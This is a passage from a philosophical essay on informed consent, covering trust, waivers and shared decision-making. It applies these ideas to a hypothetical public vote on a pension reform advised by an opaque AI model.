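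On Millum and Bromwich's account, Miguel's consent was valid. He knew that he was giving permission, how to give it, and that Dr Llewellyn would inject him with an experimental vaccine. She had told him the risks clearly. If she had hidden a known risk that would have changed his mind, his consent would have been invalid.

Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong. Millum and Bromwich respond with the case of another patient, Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. Billy realises that surgeons will open his skull and put something in it, which may be enough for valid consent. But Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. Researchers and doctors plausibly have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Someone collecting samples for a tissue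 bank need do little to meet it. A surgeon about to operate on a brain, or a researcher testing a drug in humans for the first time, should make sure that the volunteer understands the relevant facts, and sometimes test him on them.

This makes the account more plausible, but it also brings it closer to Faden and Beauchamp's. On both views, the doctor should check in risky cases that the patient has understood. They differ over whether a doctor who doesn't check has violated the patient's rights or has only looked after him badly.

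### Error and suspended judgement

Miguel not only fails to grasp the risks but believes there are none. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev argued in 2022 that the validity of consent depends on the difference between holding a false belief, as he does, and what they call suspending ignorance. A person with suspending ignorance has considered a question and holds no belief about the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their view, consent remains valid when patients know they have understood poorly and therefore withhold judgement.

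A patient who knows that she doesn't know how dangerous a drug is can take that into account. She might ask more questions, refuse, or decide that the risk is worth taking. A patient who is mistaken about the danger can't do this, because he doesn't know he is mistaken. Knowing that people are often wrong doesn't help him. If it did, a short lesson on human fallibility would be enough to make any patient's consent valid. Keren and Lev think that consent can still stand, though, if correcting the error would neither change the patient's decision nor give him reason to reconsider it.

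So if Miguel had said he had no idea how risky the vaccine was but had little to lose, his consent would have been valid. As things are, it is probably invalid, unless he would have joined the trial anyway.

Their distinction can also explain the pair of cases about the four-risk drug. In both, the volunteer naturally assumes that the researcher has told him about every serious risk she knows of. That assumption is true in the first case and false in the second, where she did not tell him about C, so the pair cannot settle whether control or error is what spoils consent. Cases like Miguel's separate the two accounts better, because the doctor was honest and the patient misunderstood on his own.

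A recent dispute about psychedelic drugs raises the related question of whether people can consent to something they know they can't imagine. In *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024) examine the argument that first-time patients cannot consent to a psychedelic experience because nobody can understand one without having had it. They doubt that psychedelic experiences differ in this way from others to which people clearly can consent. They also argue that even if these experiences do differ, informed consent requires neither full understanding nor ideal rationality.

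Villiger, also writing in 2024, defends consent to psychedelic therapy on different grounds. A severely depressed patient knows how bad her condition is and wants to escape it. If she also knows of good evidence that the therapy often helps people like her, she can choose it for that reason, even without knowing what it will feel like.

Some who reject the appeal to autonomy take ignorance more seriously. James Stacey Taylor denies in *Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance* that ignorance makes people less autonomous, but he holds that it can undermine their consent. He thinks consent has stricter requirements than autonomy.

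### Explaining again

Suppose Dr Llewellyn had noticed Miguel's mistake before the injection. The control account, like other views on which consent is meant to prevent abuse, does not easily explain why she should go over the risks again.

Millum and Bromwich can say that her duty of care requires it. Dougherty's answer makes it part of disclosure itself. He thinks the person asking for consent has to take reasonable steps to put the other person in a good position to decide, and what is reasonable depends on how much the other person appears to have understood. An information sheet may be enough for an ordinary volunteer in a low-risk study. If a volunteer says that the sheet baffles her, the researcher may have to discuss it with her, though not indefinitely.

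Dougherty's main objection to the minimal view concerns the remaining case, in which the patient still doesn't understand after everyone has done their best. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a collapsed shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. The medic could instead wait for engineers who can free him safely, with a 10% risk that the structure gives way first and kills him. Or the medic could prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language. The medic conveys through gestures that he could move the refugee, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

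The medic has hidden nothing and has explained all he can. The refugee knows that he is agreeing and that the medic will move him. Dougherty still thinks the refugee's consent is invalid, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, and that the medic should therefore do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, as he would if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty concludes that consent has two requirements. The person asking must disclose what he reasonably can, and the person agreeing must know about the major risks and the alternatives, whether or not anyone can explain them.

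He allows people to accept some ignorance. A patient who cannot understand what an operation's side effects are can still know that minor ones are likely and agree on that basis. She can also choose not to read some of the details. But he doesn't think she can take responsibility for being ignorant of whether there are major risks, or roughly how large they are.

Millum and Bromwich could reply that the refugee's thumbs-up was valid consent to being moved, and that the medic's duty of care is the only objection to moving him despite a 50% chance of paralysis. Dougherty's description seems more natural, because if the refugee woke up paralysed and learned the odds, he could fairly say that he had never agreed to that risk.

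### The case for telling people less

If patients don't have to understand everything, doctors might also be able to tell them less. Chwang, in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, argues that consent can be valid even if the doctor omits a fact, as long as that fact could not affect the patient's decision. His example is mild dehydration, which doctors can treat with either of two fluids, normal saline or lactated Ringer's solution. If the two are equally good as far as anyone knows, a doctor may use the nearer bag without mentioning the other. But a researcher comparing them has to tell patients that there are two fluids and that chance will decide which one they get. Chwang thinks researchers should be allowed to leave this out too, with certain qualifications. This would shorten consent forms and stop needless complexity from putting off potential volunteers.

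He separates what consent requires from what a decent doctor would say anyway. A man who needs his leg amputated to save his life will agree whether or not it hurts, but if he asks about the pain, his doctor should still tell him the truth.

Millum and Bromwich also complain that many consent forms are long and dense. The forms look like the terms and conditions that people accept without reading, so patients could understandably think that nobody expects them to read these either. Millum and Bromwich welcome an American rule that requires researchers to begin with a short summary of key information. They think the summary should include the little that patients have to understand, along with whatever actual participants care about and expect to hear.

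Shortening disclosures has a drawback, because disclosure can also make professionals accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers consent forms that list every very serious risk and become too long for patients to understand. If it still seems wrong to omit any of those risks, disclosure must have some purpose besides understanding. A government could meet both aims by publishing a short summary for voters and a full technical report for journalists and rival economists. Experiments are needed to test whether people understand shorter documents better. In the 2026 article *Grammar of ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, Bair also questions the habit of treating understanding as a private mental state that follows once a patient receives adequate information. A ministry that only shortens its leaflet may be making the same assumption.

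### Two voters and the 85% figure

Ana and Ben, two hypothetical voters, both vote "yes" to the pension reform. Ana reads the two-page summary and decides that she can't tell whether the 85% figure is right. She votes "yes" because she could put up with 14 more months of work even if the forecast turned out to be worthless. Ben reads the same summary and takes the 85% as a guarantee that his pension is safe.

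Millum and Bromwich's account treats the two voters alike. Both know that they are voting, how to vote "no", and that a "yes" majority lets the government raise the retirement age by 14 months. If the ministry's summary was honest and clear, both have consented. But a voter who believed that the change applied only to people who had not started work would be like Vincent with the needle, and might not have agreed to a later retirement for himself. On this view, the wording of the ballot question matters more than whether voters can follow the forecast.

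The ministry would still have to disclose the material facts it knows, including the model's opacity. It would not have to explain the model's reasoning, because it doesn't know what that reasoning is. Opacity alone would therefore not prevent citizens from validly consenting to AI advice.

But the same rule means that a ministry has less to disclose if it never tests the model. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who is unaware of a risk recently reported in leading journals has failed in her professional duty to keep up with her field, but that her volunteer's consent is still valid. Dougherty's principle is stricter, because it covers what the person asking for consent could reasonably be expected to know. He contrasts a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew the danger, with one who does it in 2000. If the ministry skipped an obvious check, such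 as whether the model could have predicted the past 30 years, and the check would have changed people's votes, then on Dougherty's principle it could not appeal to those votes as consent. His principle seems better for AI advice, because officials largely decide how much to find out about a model.

Keren and Lev's distinction separates Ana from Ben. Neither can check the model, but Ana knows she can't and has allowed for it. Ben doesn't believe there is a 15% chance of failure, so he hasn't allowed for it. His consent is invalid unless he would still have consented if he had believed it.

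Ana's position is less secure on Dougherty's view, because she has to know roughly how large the major risks are. If she doesn't trust the figure, she may have no idea whether the chance of failure is 15% or 60%. Villiger's argument doesn't help her much either. A depressed patient knows from experience that her present condition is bad, and trials can show how similar patients have done. Ana has mostly the government's word that the fund is in trouble, and no country has tried this model's advice before. She might decide to trust the government's judgement, but then her consent would rest on that trust instead of her own assessment of the gamble.

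In a clinic, Ben's doctor could spot his mistake and explain again. In a secret ballot, nobody knows which voters are mistaken, but the ministry could survey people beforehand. If many of them read the 85% as a guarantee, officials would know that their summary misleads. They could then say that the model estimates the fund has about 15 chances in 100 of running out of money. Keeping the old wording would risk the kind of control that invalidates consent on Millum and Bromwich's account, and the reasonable steps on Dougherty's account would now include a correction. Ben's error might start as his own fault, but the ministry would share the blame once it knew the error was common.

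Enough voters like Ben could affect the result. Suppose again that 55 of every 100 voters choose "yes", and that 12 of them would have voted "no" if they had understood the figure. Without those 12, "yes" has 43 votes, fewer than the 45 for "no". An honest, lawful vote could therefore produce a majority made up partly of mistaken votes. This doesn't show that the reform should have lost, because some "no" voters may have been mistaken too.

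If this came to light only after the vote, Miller and Wertheimer could say that a government that had explained the reform fairly did nothing wrong by going ahead. But the public would have reason to ask for its permission back, like the neighbour who gave away her lawn blower by mistake. Unlike an amputation, the reform can be reversed, since parliament can lower the retirement age again before most people have worked a day longer. That is a reason to hold a second vote, even if no court would order one.

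## The view that consent can rest on trust in the adviser

Ana could not tell whether the 85% figure was right. She might still have voted "yes" because she trusted the ministry that published it. Patients often decide this way. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of qualitative research, found that trust was a theme in almost half the studies it covered. One patient with gallstones didn't want to hear any argument and "just wanted the gallbladder out". Patients with this much faith in surgery paid little attention to its risks or the alternatives.

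Faden and Beauchamp would deny that such patients have authorised the operation. Defenders of trust-based consent think that some of them have consented, because a patient may be able to judge whether the surgeon is trustworthy without being able to judge the surgery itself.

### Reliance and submission

Suppose two people agree to have their gallbladders removed, and neither knows anything about bile ducts. The first wants the pain to stop. She asks how often the surgeon has done the operation, learns that he has nothing to gain from it beyond his salary, and knows she could go elsewhere. The second assumes that nobody says no to a surgeon. Both rely on someone else's medical knowledge, but only the first has decided whom to rely on and for what purpose, rather than submitting.

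*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* argues that trust also has a built-in limit. People who trust someone don't spell out exactly what he may do, and they can't watch him all the time, but it must be possible to show them what he did and why. A surgeon fails this test if his patient would walk out on learning his real reason for recommending the operation, even if she never learns it.

Writers on trust make three independent claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that asking for consent protects people's trust in doctors. The second is that trust can replace information as the basis of a person's consent. The third is that someone who defers to an expert can still be governing her own life. A government that accepted the first claim would learn nothing from it about whether its voters had consented.

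### Consent as a protection for trust

Onora O'Neill defended this claim in her 2002 book *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*. She thought bioethicists had overemphasized autonomy and neglected trust, and that informed consent matters partly because it helps restore trust.

Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, sets out a simplified version of the argument, in which medicine depends on public trust, it is usually wrong to jeopardise that trust by forcing or deceiving patients, and doctors should therefore get informed consent. To show what is at stake, Eyal points to the distrust of medicine among many African Americans, which has roots in slavery and in the Tuskegee study, where government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. This distrust partly explains why African Americans visit doctors less often and are less likely to join trials.

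Eyal then raises a series of objections. In the most direct, a patient has refused a drug that would probably help him. A nurse could add it to his drip while he sleeps, and nobody outside the medical team would ever find out. Public trust would not suffer, yet giving him the drug still seems wrong. A defender could reply that such secrets occasionally come out, and that people would then suspect doctors everywhere of doing this. Eyal answers that the chance of discovery is sometimes too small to outweigh the benefit to the patient.

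Another objection is that honesty can reduce trust. Eyal imagines a surgeon who admits that an experimental operation will probably advance her career and make her rich, but adds that she wouldn't recommend it unless it were promising. Her patient might wonder what she hasn't admitted. In interviews about medical research, African-American participants said that consent forms were there to protect hospitals from lawsuits. A ministry that cared only about maintaining trust would have reason to keep quiet about its pension model's worst failures.

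Eyal also suspects that the argument assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. Doctors depend on their patients' trust largely because they may not hospitalize and treat people by force. If they were allowed to, trust would matter much less.

O'Neill has a partial defence, since she described consent requirements as one aspect of trustworthy institutions, and being trustworthy is different from being trusted. The nurse who drugs the sleeping man is untrustworthy even if nobody finds out. But Eyal points out that trustworthy doctors are not always trusted, so making institutions trustworthy would not necessarily end a crisis of trust. O'Neill would also need another reason why doctors shouldn't manipulate people into trusting them, and that reason might be enough to justify informed consent by itself.

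His objections concern how consent procedures affect trust, not whether trust can substitute for understanding, so they do not count against the other two claims.

### Trust in place of information

In *Is Consent Based on Trust Morally Inferior to Consent Based on Information?*, Kongsholm and Kappel (2017) observe that many research participants don't use the information they get, and instead agree because they trust the researcher or the research enterprise. They conclude that this kind of consent protects autonomy, voluntariness, and freedom from manipulation and exploitation no worse than consent based on information does.

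The conclusion is more plausible for some doctors than for others. *An Exploratory Study on Information Manipulation by Doctors* reports a survey in Japan in which more than 60% of responding doctors said they had manipulated information when explaining treatments to patients. A similar share thought this was ethically acceptable. The doctors may have meant well, but a patient who relied entirely on her doctor's good character would have no way of noticing the manipulation. Information would give her at least a chance of detecting it.

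Trust can also hide mistakes. *All you Need is Trust?* describes people in Sri Lanka who had joined a genetic research project. Some seem to have agreed knowing that they didn't fully understand it. In Keren and Lev's terms, they were suspending ignorance, as Ana did, and trust gave them a reason to go ahead. Others were wrong about how they would benefit. They were in error, as Ben was, and trusting the researchers did nothing to correct them.

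Facts about the adviser can themselves be treated as information, which softens the contrast between trust and informed consent. *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) adopts Dougherty's distinction between descriptive and contextual information but argues, against him, that either kind can be enough for valid consent. If evidence of a doctor's trustworthiness counts as contextual information, a patient who knows very little about a drug but a great deal about her doctor isn't uninformed.

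Segerdahl (2017), replying to Kongsholm and Kappel, objects to dividing consent into two kinds and treats information and trust as two dimensions of the same consent. He points to a proposal for biobanks, which store donated tissue for later research. Staff would explain that they can't list the studies that will use a sample, because nobody has designed them yet. They would describe the kind of research the biobank supports and tell donors they may restrict how it uses their tissue. The donor still has to trust the biobank, but she knows what she is trusting it with. This seems better than unconditional trust, and it would suit a ministry that has to admit it can't fully explain its model.

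Burgess (2025), in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational*, puts more weight on trustworthiness than on comprehension. He draws on research suggesting that people save mental effort when deciding whether to join a study. They judge how much thought the decision deserves by how important it seems and how trustworthy the people and setting appear, and they do much of this before any conscious reasoning. Burgess thinks the usual model of consent sets unrealistic goals, concentrates on paperwork and often displaces the responsibilities of institutions and professionals.

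If he is right, asking institutions to deserve trust is more realistic than asking everyone to study the subject. But people react to the appearance of trustworthiness, which a dishonest adviser can imitate. A ministry could win more trust by printing its leaflet on heavy paper with a university crest, without becoming any more trustworthy.

### Deferring to an expert and still deciding

In *Expertise and Autonomy in Medical Decision Making*, Brown asks the reader to imagine being a patient with severe headaches, dizziness and a nasty cough. A doctor diagnoses "maladitis" and says a week of "anti-mal" should clear it up. The patient has never heard of either and has little to go on except the doctor's word.

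Taking a doctor's word needn't conflict with autonomy. If mistakes undermine autonomy, as Faden and Beauchamp think, then believing a competent expert often protects it. A man choosing a vasectomy has to know that it will make him infertile, but he can learn this from his doctor without studying how the body makes sperm. Autonomy also doesn't require people to work everything out alone, since someone can take a friend's advice and still be autonomous. An expert's statement is a kind of evidence, and a patient can weigh it by considering whether the doctor is knowledgeable, careful and on her side.

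Some philosophers go further and say that laypeople should set aside their own judgement altogether when they can identify an expert. This seems too strong for medicine, since doctors are often less expert than their patients suppose. When researchers asked doctors three simple numerical questions, including converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000, between 28% and 40% got at least one wrong. A patient who overrates her doctor gives his advice too much weight because of a false belief about something central to her decision. Another patient may know the doctor's limits and still conclude that his guess is better than hers, in which case she defers just as much but with more autonomy.

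The patient also needs a real chance to go against the advice. Patients can legally refuse almost any treatment, but that right is of limited use if no doctor will provide the treatment they want instead.

*Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists Mikhail Valdman among the critics of autonomy. In his 2010 article "Outsourcing Self-Government", Valdman asks whether running one's own life is valuable in itself, or whether it would be reasonable to let someone else run it better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* similarly suggests that someone who badly wants a satisfying career and a suitable partner might welcome experts who could choose both for her.

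Most people would object to that, partly because no such experts exist. Even if they did, the argument would show only that handing over a decision can be wise. Consent would still require the person to hand it over, and the experts would have no right to take it otherwise, just as a gifted investor may not seize a careless friend's savings.

### Why patients can rely on doctors

A patient rarely has to assess a doctor from scratch, because others have already done part of the assessment. Examiners have tested the doctor, and a licensing body can stop her from practising. She has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of her own, and the patient can sue her for negligence. The patient doesn't have to understand medicine for these safeguards to apply.

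The law also entitles patients to information about their doctor's motives. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Moore alleged that Golde had already planned to use the tissue for research. For almost seven years after the operation, Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles for appointments where Golde took blood and other samples. The university patented a line of cells derived from Moore's, and Golde acquired a financial stake in its development.

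In Moore v. Regents of the University of California, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor who seeks consent must disclose any personal interest, financial or scientific, that may affect his medical judgement. The duty applies even if the patient needs the operation. The court rejected Moore's separate claim that he still owned the cells taken from his body. Moore could have understood every detail of the surgery without knowing that he had a reason to be wary of the doctor recommending it.

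Eyal's worry about the candid surgeon also applies when doctors disclose conflicts of interest, because patients may trust them less afterward. But if a patient's consent rests on trust, this can be an improvement, since her trust may now be closer to what her doctor deserves.

Finally, a patient can ask another doctor for a second opinion, which may catch a mistake. The freedom to do so also distinguishes relying on a doctor from submitting to one. A second opinion works best if the second doctor earns nothing from the first one's plan.

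These protections are weaker in research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the relationship between an investigator and a participant is hardly fiduciary, since research aims to produce general knowledge. This is a problem for the pension vote, because a government that acts on a new kind of AI advice resembles an investigator trying out a treatment at least as much as it resembles a family doctor prescribing a familiar one.

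### What patients can hand over

A patient who trusts her doctor may prefer not to hear about the risks. She can waive her right to the information or ask someone else to decide. This differs from ordinary consent on trust, in which she still agrees to a particular treatment.

The usual argument for allowing waivers is that informed consent is a right and not a duty. If the right exists to serve autonomy, people should be able to waive it by an autonomous choice. A patient might want the medical team or her village elder to make the key decisions. The easiest waivers to accept are those the patient can cancel, such as a request to be spared the details unless she asks for them later. Since 2018, American federal rules have let people who give blood in one trial authorise its use in future trials without agreeing to each one.

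Other rights seem impossible to give up. Nobody can sell himself into slavery, and a volunteer probably can't sign away his right to leave a clinical trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be able to waive many rights to disclosure, but perhaps not the right to withdraw permission for an intrusion into their bodies. It adds that philosophers have no developed theory of which rights can be waived.

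Bioethicists usually resist a general waiver, in which the patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. The patient can't know what she is permitting, and if she can't withdraw the waiver, she has put herself under someone else's control. Also, if one signature excused a hospital from all further explanation, busy staff would have a strong incentive to get it from every patient on arrival.

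Democracies draw a similar line. Citizens leave most decisions to representatives, but they can't sign away the right to vote.

In the pension vote, a citizen who throws the leaflet away and votes as the ministry advises has waived information about one proposal. That seems unobjectionable. Voting to accept whatever retirement age the model recommends every year from now on would be different, because it would be a general waiver. An opaque model makes such a waiver worse, because voters could not foresee what it would recommend in 2040. If a law instead tied the retirement age to life expectancy by a published formula, they could roughly foresee what they were permitting.

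A waiver in a clinic also affects only the patient who gives it. If nine voters in ten don't want to know about the risks, the ministry still has to explain them to the tenth, and it can't ask each voter which group she belongs to. The ministry should therefore publish the information for everyone and let those who don't want it ignore it.

### Who would have the physician's duties

Clara, a third invented voter, votes "yes" without reading the summary. The pensions ministry has paid her widow's pension on time for eleven years, and she trusts it. Eyal notes that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. Clara has good evidence that the ministry pays reliably, but almost none that it can choose and check an AI system. To defer autonomously, she would need some reason to trust it with that task.

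The AI model itself is poorly suited to a voter's trust. It has no licence to lose, can't pay damages, and has no duty of loyalty to anyone. Voters may be able to rely on it as patients rely on a hospital scanner, but patients also have a radiologist who is accountable for what she tells them about the scan.

The developer knows more than anyone about how the model was trained and where it has failed. But its client is the ministry, and it presumably wants another contract. The developer's nearest counterpart in medicine is a drug manufacturer, which under American law usually has to warn the prescribing doctor, who then warns the patient. By analogy, the developer would have to tell the ministry everything it knows about the model's weaknesses.

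The ministry has the strongest claim to the physician's role because it set the model's goal, wrote the summary, and is asking for permission to do something it will then enforce. The Nuremberg rule against delegation would bar it from passing responsibility for the public's consent to a software company.

But the ministry differs from an ordinary physician. It might have wanted a later retirement age for budgetary reasons before anyone ran the model, which would put it in something like Golde's position. It also serves millions of people whose interests conflict. A reform that helps a 25-year-old contributor may delay the 61-year-old roofer's retirement by 14 months, so the ministry can be impartial between them but can't put each one's interests first. Liability is also weak, because the ministers will probably have retired long before anyone knows whether the fund survives to 2060.

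An independent reviewer could partly make up for this by giving a second opinion. Economists with no stake in the result could test the model on past decades, compare it with rival forecasts and publish what they found. But voters would have little reason to believe them if the ministry had picked them or could edit their report. A reviewer can't take over the ministry's duties, because the reviewer doesn't ask for the public's permission or carry out the reform.

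It therefore seems best to divide the work but leave the responsibility with the ministry. Otherwise, after a failure, the ministry could say it followed the model, the developer could say it only supplied a tool, and the reviewer could say it was only asked to check the arithmetic.

### What voters would have to know about the adviser

Clara would need the kind of information that Golde withheld from Moore and some evidence of competence, but not details of birth rates or wage growth. The ministry might add a page to its leaflet disclosing that it had proposed a later retirement age two years before it commissioned the model, and that the developer would receive a second contract if the reform passed. The page would also report how well the model did when tested on the past 30 years, name the reviewers, and say who appointed them and what the developer had refused to show them. It would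 name the minister or official who must answer to parliament if the advice proves wrong.

Most of this is easier to understand than a solvency forecast. Anyone can see why a second contract matters. The track record is harder to interpret, and it is unclear how well people can tell when an AI adviser deserves their trust. A voter who uses a waiver to leave the analysis to others still needs such a page to decide whether they are fit to do it.

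Trust gives less guidance when the advisers disagree. Bioethicists dispute how much expert authority depends on the public. Alberto Giubilini and two colleagues argue that people have such authority only if the public regards them as experts. Watson (2025) disagrees in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, and thinks the public is not equipped to settle disputes between experts. If two of the three reviewers accepted the 85% figure and the third put the fund's chances at 50%, Clara could learn that they disagreed, but she probably couldn't work out who was right. A patient whose surgeons disagree can often see another one or put off the operation, but Clara can vote only on the day of the ballot.

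## The view that citizens supply the values and experts the facts

Clara may not know which reviewer is right about the fund's chances, but she can probably say whether she would rather work longer or pay higher contributions. Shared decision-making uses this kind of knowledge. The doctor brings the evidence about each treatment, the patient brings her aims and values, and they decide together. In the political version, citizens would say what a policy should achieve, and experts, perhaps with AI's help, would work out how to achieve it.

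### Four ways of advising a patient

In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, Emanuel and Emanuel (1992) imagine four doctors advising the same patient. She is 43, has early breast cancer, and has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. She could have the whole breast removed, or have only the lump removed and then receive radiation. Either way, she has about an 80% chance of living another ten years. Studies conflict on whether adding chemotherapy would help her.

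The paternalistic doctor decides what is best and tells the patient enough to make her agree. For example, the doctor prefers to remove only the lump because the result looks better, and has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. The doctor adds that a few months of chemotherapy are worth the hardship.

In the informative model, the doctor gives the patient the survival rates and the conflicting studies but no recommendation. The model assumes that the patient already knows what she values and lacks only the facts.

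The interpretive doctor helps the patient work out what she wants. She wants to fight the cancer but also to put her life back together, so the doctor suggests radiation without chemotherapy and asks, "Do I understand you?"

The deliberative doctor goes further and discusses what the patient ought to value. The doctor tells her she should consider joining a chemotherapy trial, partly because women in earlier trials made her own treatment possible.

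The Emanuels prefer the deliberative doctor. They think that people govern themselves only if they sometimes question their own wishes, and that this usually takes a conversation with someone else. They quote a passage from Plato's *Laws* in which a doctor who treats slaves gives orders like a dictator, while one who treats free men prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them.

The idea that citizens supply the values and experts the facts comes closest to the informative model. The Emanuels think much of the writing about shared decision-making also describes this model under a different name. Its advocates spoke of mutual dialogue, but several made the doctor responsible for the facts and the patient responsible for the values.

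### Sharing the whole decision

According to *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1997), a shared decision requires that at least the doctor and the patient take part, that both share information, that both try to build a consensus about the treatment, and that they agree on one. Charles and her colleagues had in mind patients with potentially fatal illnesses who had several treatment options and very uncertain prospects.

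Two years later, in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, the same three researchers divided the decision into three stages: exchanging information, discussing preferences and choosing a treatment (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999). A doctor who merely informs the patient contributes only to the first stage. In the shared model, doctor and patient take part in all three stages, and the doctor also says which treatment he or she prefers and why.

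Many doctors found this hard to put into practice, so Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, broke it down into conversations that a busy clinician could learn:

1. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers support and asks about the patient's goals.
2. In "option talk", they compare the alternatives, including the harms and benefits of each.
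3. In "decision talk", the doctor asks what matters most to the patient and helps her reach a decision.

The patient's initial preferences should become informed ones through this process, which may take several visits. She can return to an earlier step.

Elwyn and his colleagues revised the model after consulting 19 researchers and clinicians, 153 people from online groups interested in the subject, and 316 practising doctors. Of the doctors, 59% thought the model could be helpful in practice. Only seven of the 153 described themselves as patients, so the consultation was better evidence of what professionals would be willing to teach than of whether patients decide better with the model.

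Shared decision-making also requires more than one reasonable option. *A Typology of Shared Decision Making, Informed Consent, and Simple Consent* (Whitney, McGuire and McCullough, 2004) contrasts the breast cancer patient, who can choose between two reasonable treatments, with a man who needs surgery for a gunshot wound to the abdomen. He may refuse the surgery, but he has no reasonable alternative. His doctors should get his informed consent if there is time, but they have no decision to share with him.

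A ballot that offers one pension plan and the word "no" puts voters in the wounded patient's position. But his wound limits his options, whereas the ministry limited the voters' options by leaving higher contributions and smaller pensions off the ballot. Whitney and his colleagues say that a doctor usually has "decisional priority", meaning that the doctor makes the first recommendation while the patient keeps the final say. In the pension vote, this priority gives the ministry and its model a great deal of power, because voters can only accept or reject a single proposal.

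One remedy is to put several plans on the ballot. Another comes from John Stuart Mill, who wanted a commission of legal experts to draft laws. According to *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022), Mill would have let the elected assembly accept a draft, reject it or send it back. Voters who could send the pension plan back would be slightly closer to the breast cancer patient's position, but they would also need a way to tell the ministry what to change.

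### What decision aids achieve

A ministry cannot hold three conversations with each voter. In hospitals, patient decision aids such as leaflets or websites are a partial substitute for these conversations. They set out the decision, give the evidence for each option and help people work out what matters to them.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combines 209 randomised trials of these aids, with 107,698 participants in total. The trials covered 71 different decisions, most often about heart treatments and cancer screening, and compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

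| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risk | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches the person's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |

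Decision aids used during a consultation made it only about a minute and a half longer. People who had used one regretted their decisions about as much as people who had not.

These are good results for a cheap intervention, but the ratios don't show how many people still misunderstand. If 30% of patients would judge a risk correctly without an aid, about 58% would with one, and 42% would still be wrong. The reviewers were less certain about the match between patients' choices and their values, which is the result that matters most for this view of consent.

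A pension leaflet designed as a decision aid could plausibly help voters in the same way, and citizens in some places already write guides for other voters. But medical aids draw on what happened to earlier patients, while the pension leaflet would have to use the model's forecasts. A voter who remembered the 85% would therefore count as well informed even if the figure was badly wrong.

### Citizens choose the aims

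The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed the division of labour for democracies in several works, including *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He thinks ordinary citizens can discuss and choose their society's aims. They would have to master economics, sociology and political science to know the best way to achieve those aims, so he leaves the means to legislators and the experts who help them.

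Citizens would then vote for policies whose workings they don't understand. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), Christiano defends this against critics of democracy who assume that a person acts with good reason only if she grasps the direct reasons for her action herself. He replies that hardly anyone meets this demand in modern life. People act on the judgement of doctors, mechanics and friends, often knowing very little about the matter, and would be much worse off if they couldn't.

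He also has historical evidence that people can use a vote to get what they want without much expertise. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 improved the economic position of Black Southerners and of poor white Southerners, whom poll taxes and literacy tests had also kept from voting. Southern states had cut funding for Black schools after taking the vote away from Black citizens, and much of that funding returned soon after the Act, though presumably few of the new voters were experts in public finance.

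This supports Christiano's claim about aims better than it supports holding a single vote on an AI system's plan. The new voters chose representatives year after year and could remove those who disappointed them, so they could learn from results. The pension voters vote only once, and the result will not be clear until 2060.

Experts have no special claim to choose the aims, either. During the coronavirus pandemic, epidemiologists knew more than most people about how the virus spread, but as Christensen and colleagues point out, this knowledge did not settle how to weigh deaths against economic losses, social costs and restrictions on civil liberties.

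A strict division between aims and means is hard to apply to the breast cancer patient, however. Her two treatments serve the aim of survival equally well, but she still has a great deal to decide. Whitney and colleagues list things that might matter to a woman in her position, including body image, sexuality, fear of recurrence, cost, travel and time off work. If she could say only that she wanted to live, her doctor would have to make a very personal choice for her.

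Citizens also care about how a policy achieves its aims. Two plans might keep the pension fund equally solvent, one by making people work longer and the other by taking more of their pay. Defenders of the division between citizens and experts can count retiring early and keeping one's pay as further aims, which seems right. But then the list of aims starts to look like a description of the policies, and citizens can't complete the list until they know roughly what each policy would do to them.

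### A pension choice in numbers

Suppose the ministry compares the model's plan with a plan to raise contributions. It scores both from 0 to 10 on three aims. The score for solvency is the percentage chance that the fund survives to 2060, divided by ten, so the 85% becomes 8.5. Higher contributions would give the fund a 70% chance, for a score of 7. Analysts rate how well each plan would do on the other two aims. Each voter then gives every aim a weight, a number showing how much the voter cares about it.

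The 25-year-old contributor chooses the weights in this table:

| Aim | Weight | Retiring 14 months later | Higher contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund that is solvent in 2060 | 5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| More years in retirement | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| More take-home pay | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **72.5** | **65** |

The ministry multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For later retirement, the total is (5 × 8.5) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 8) = 72.5. Her weights favour the model's plan.

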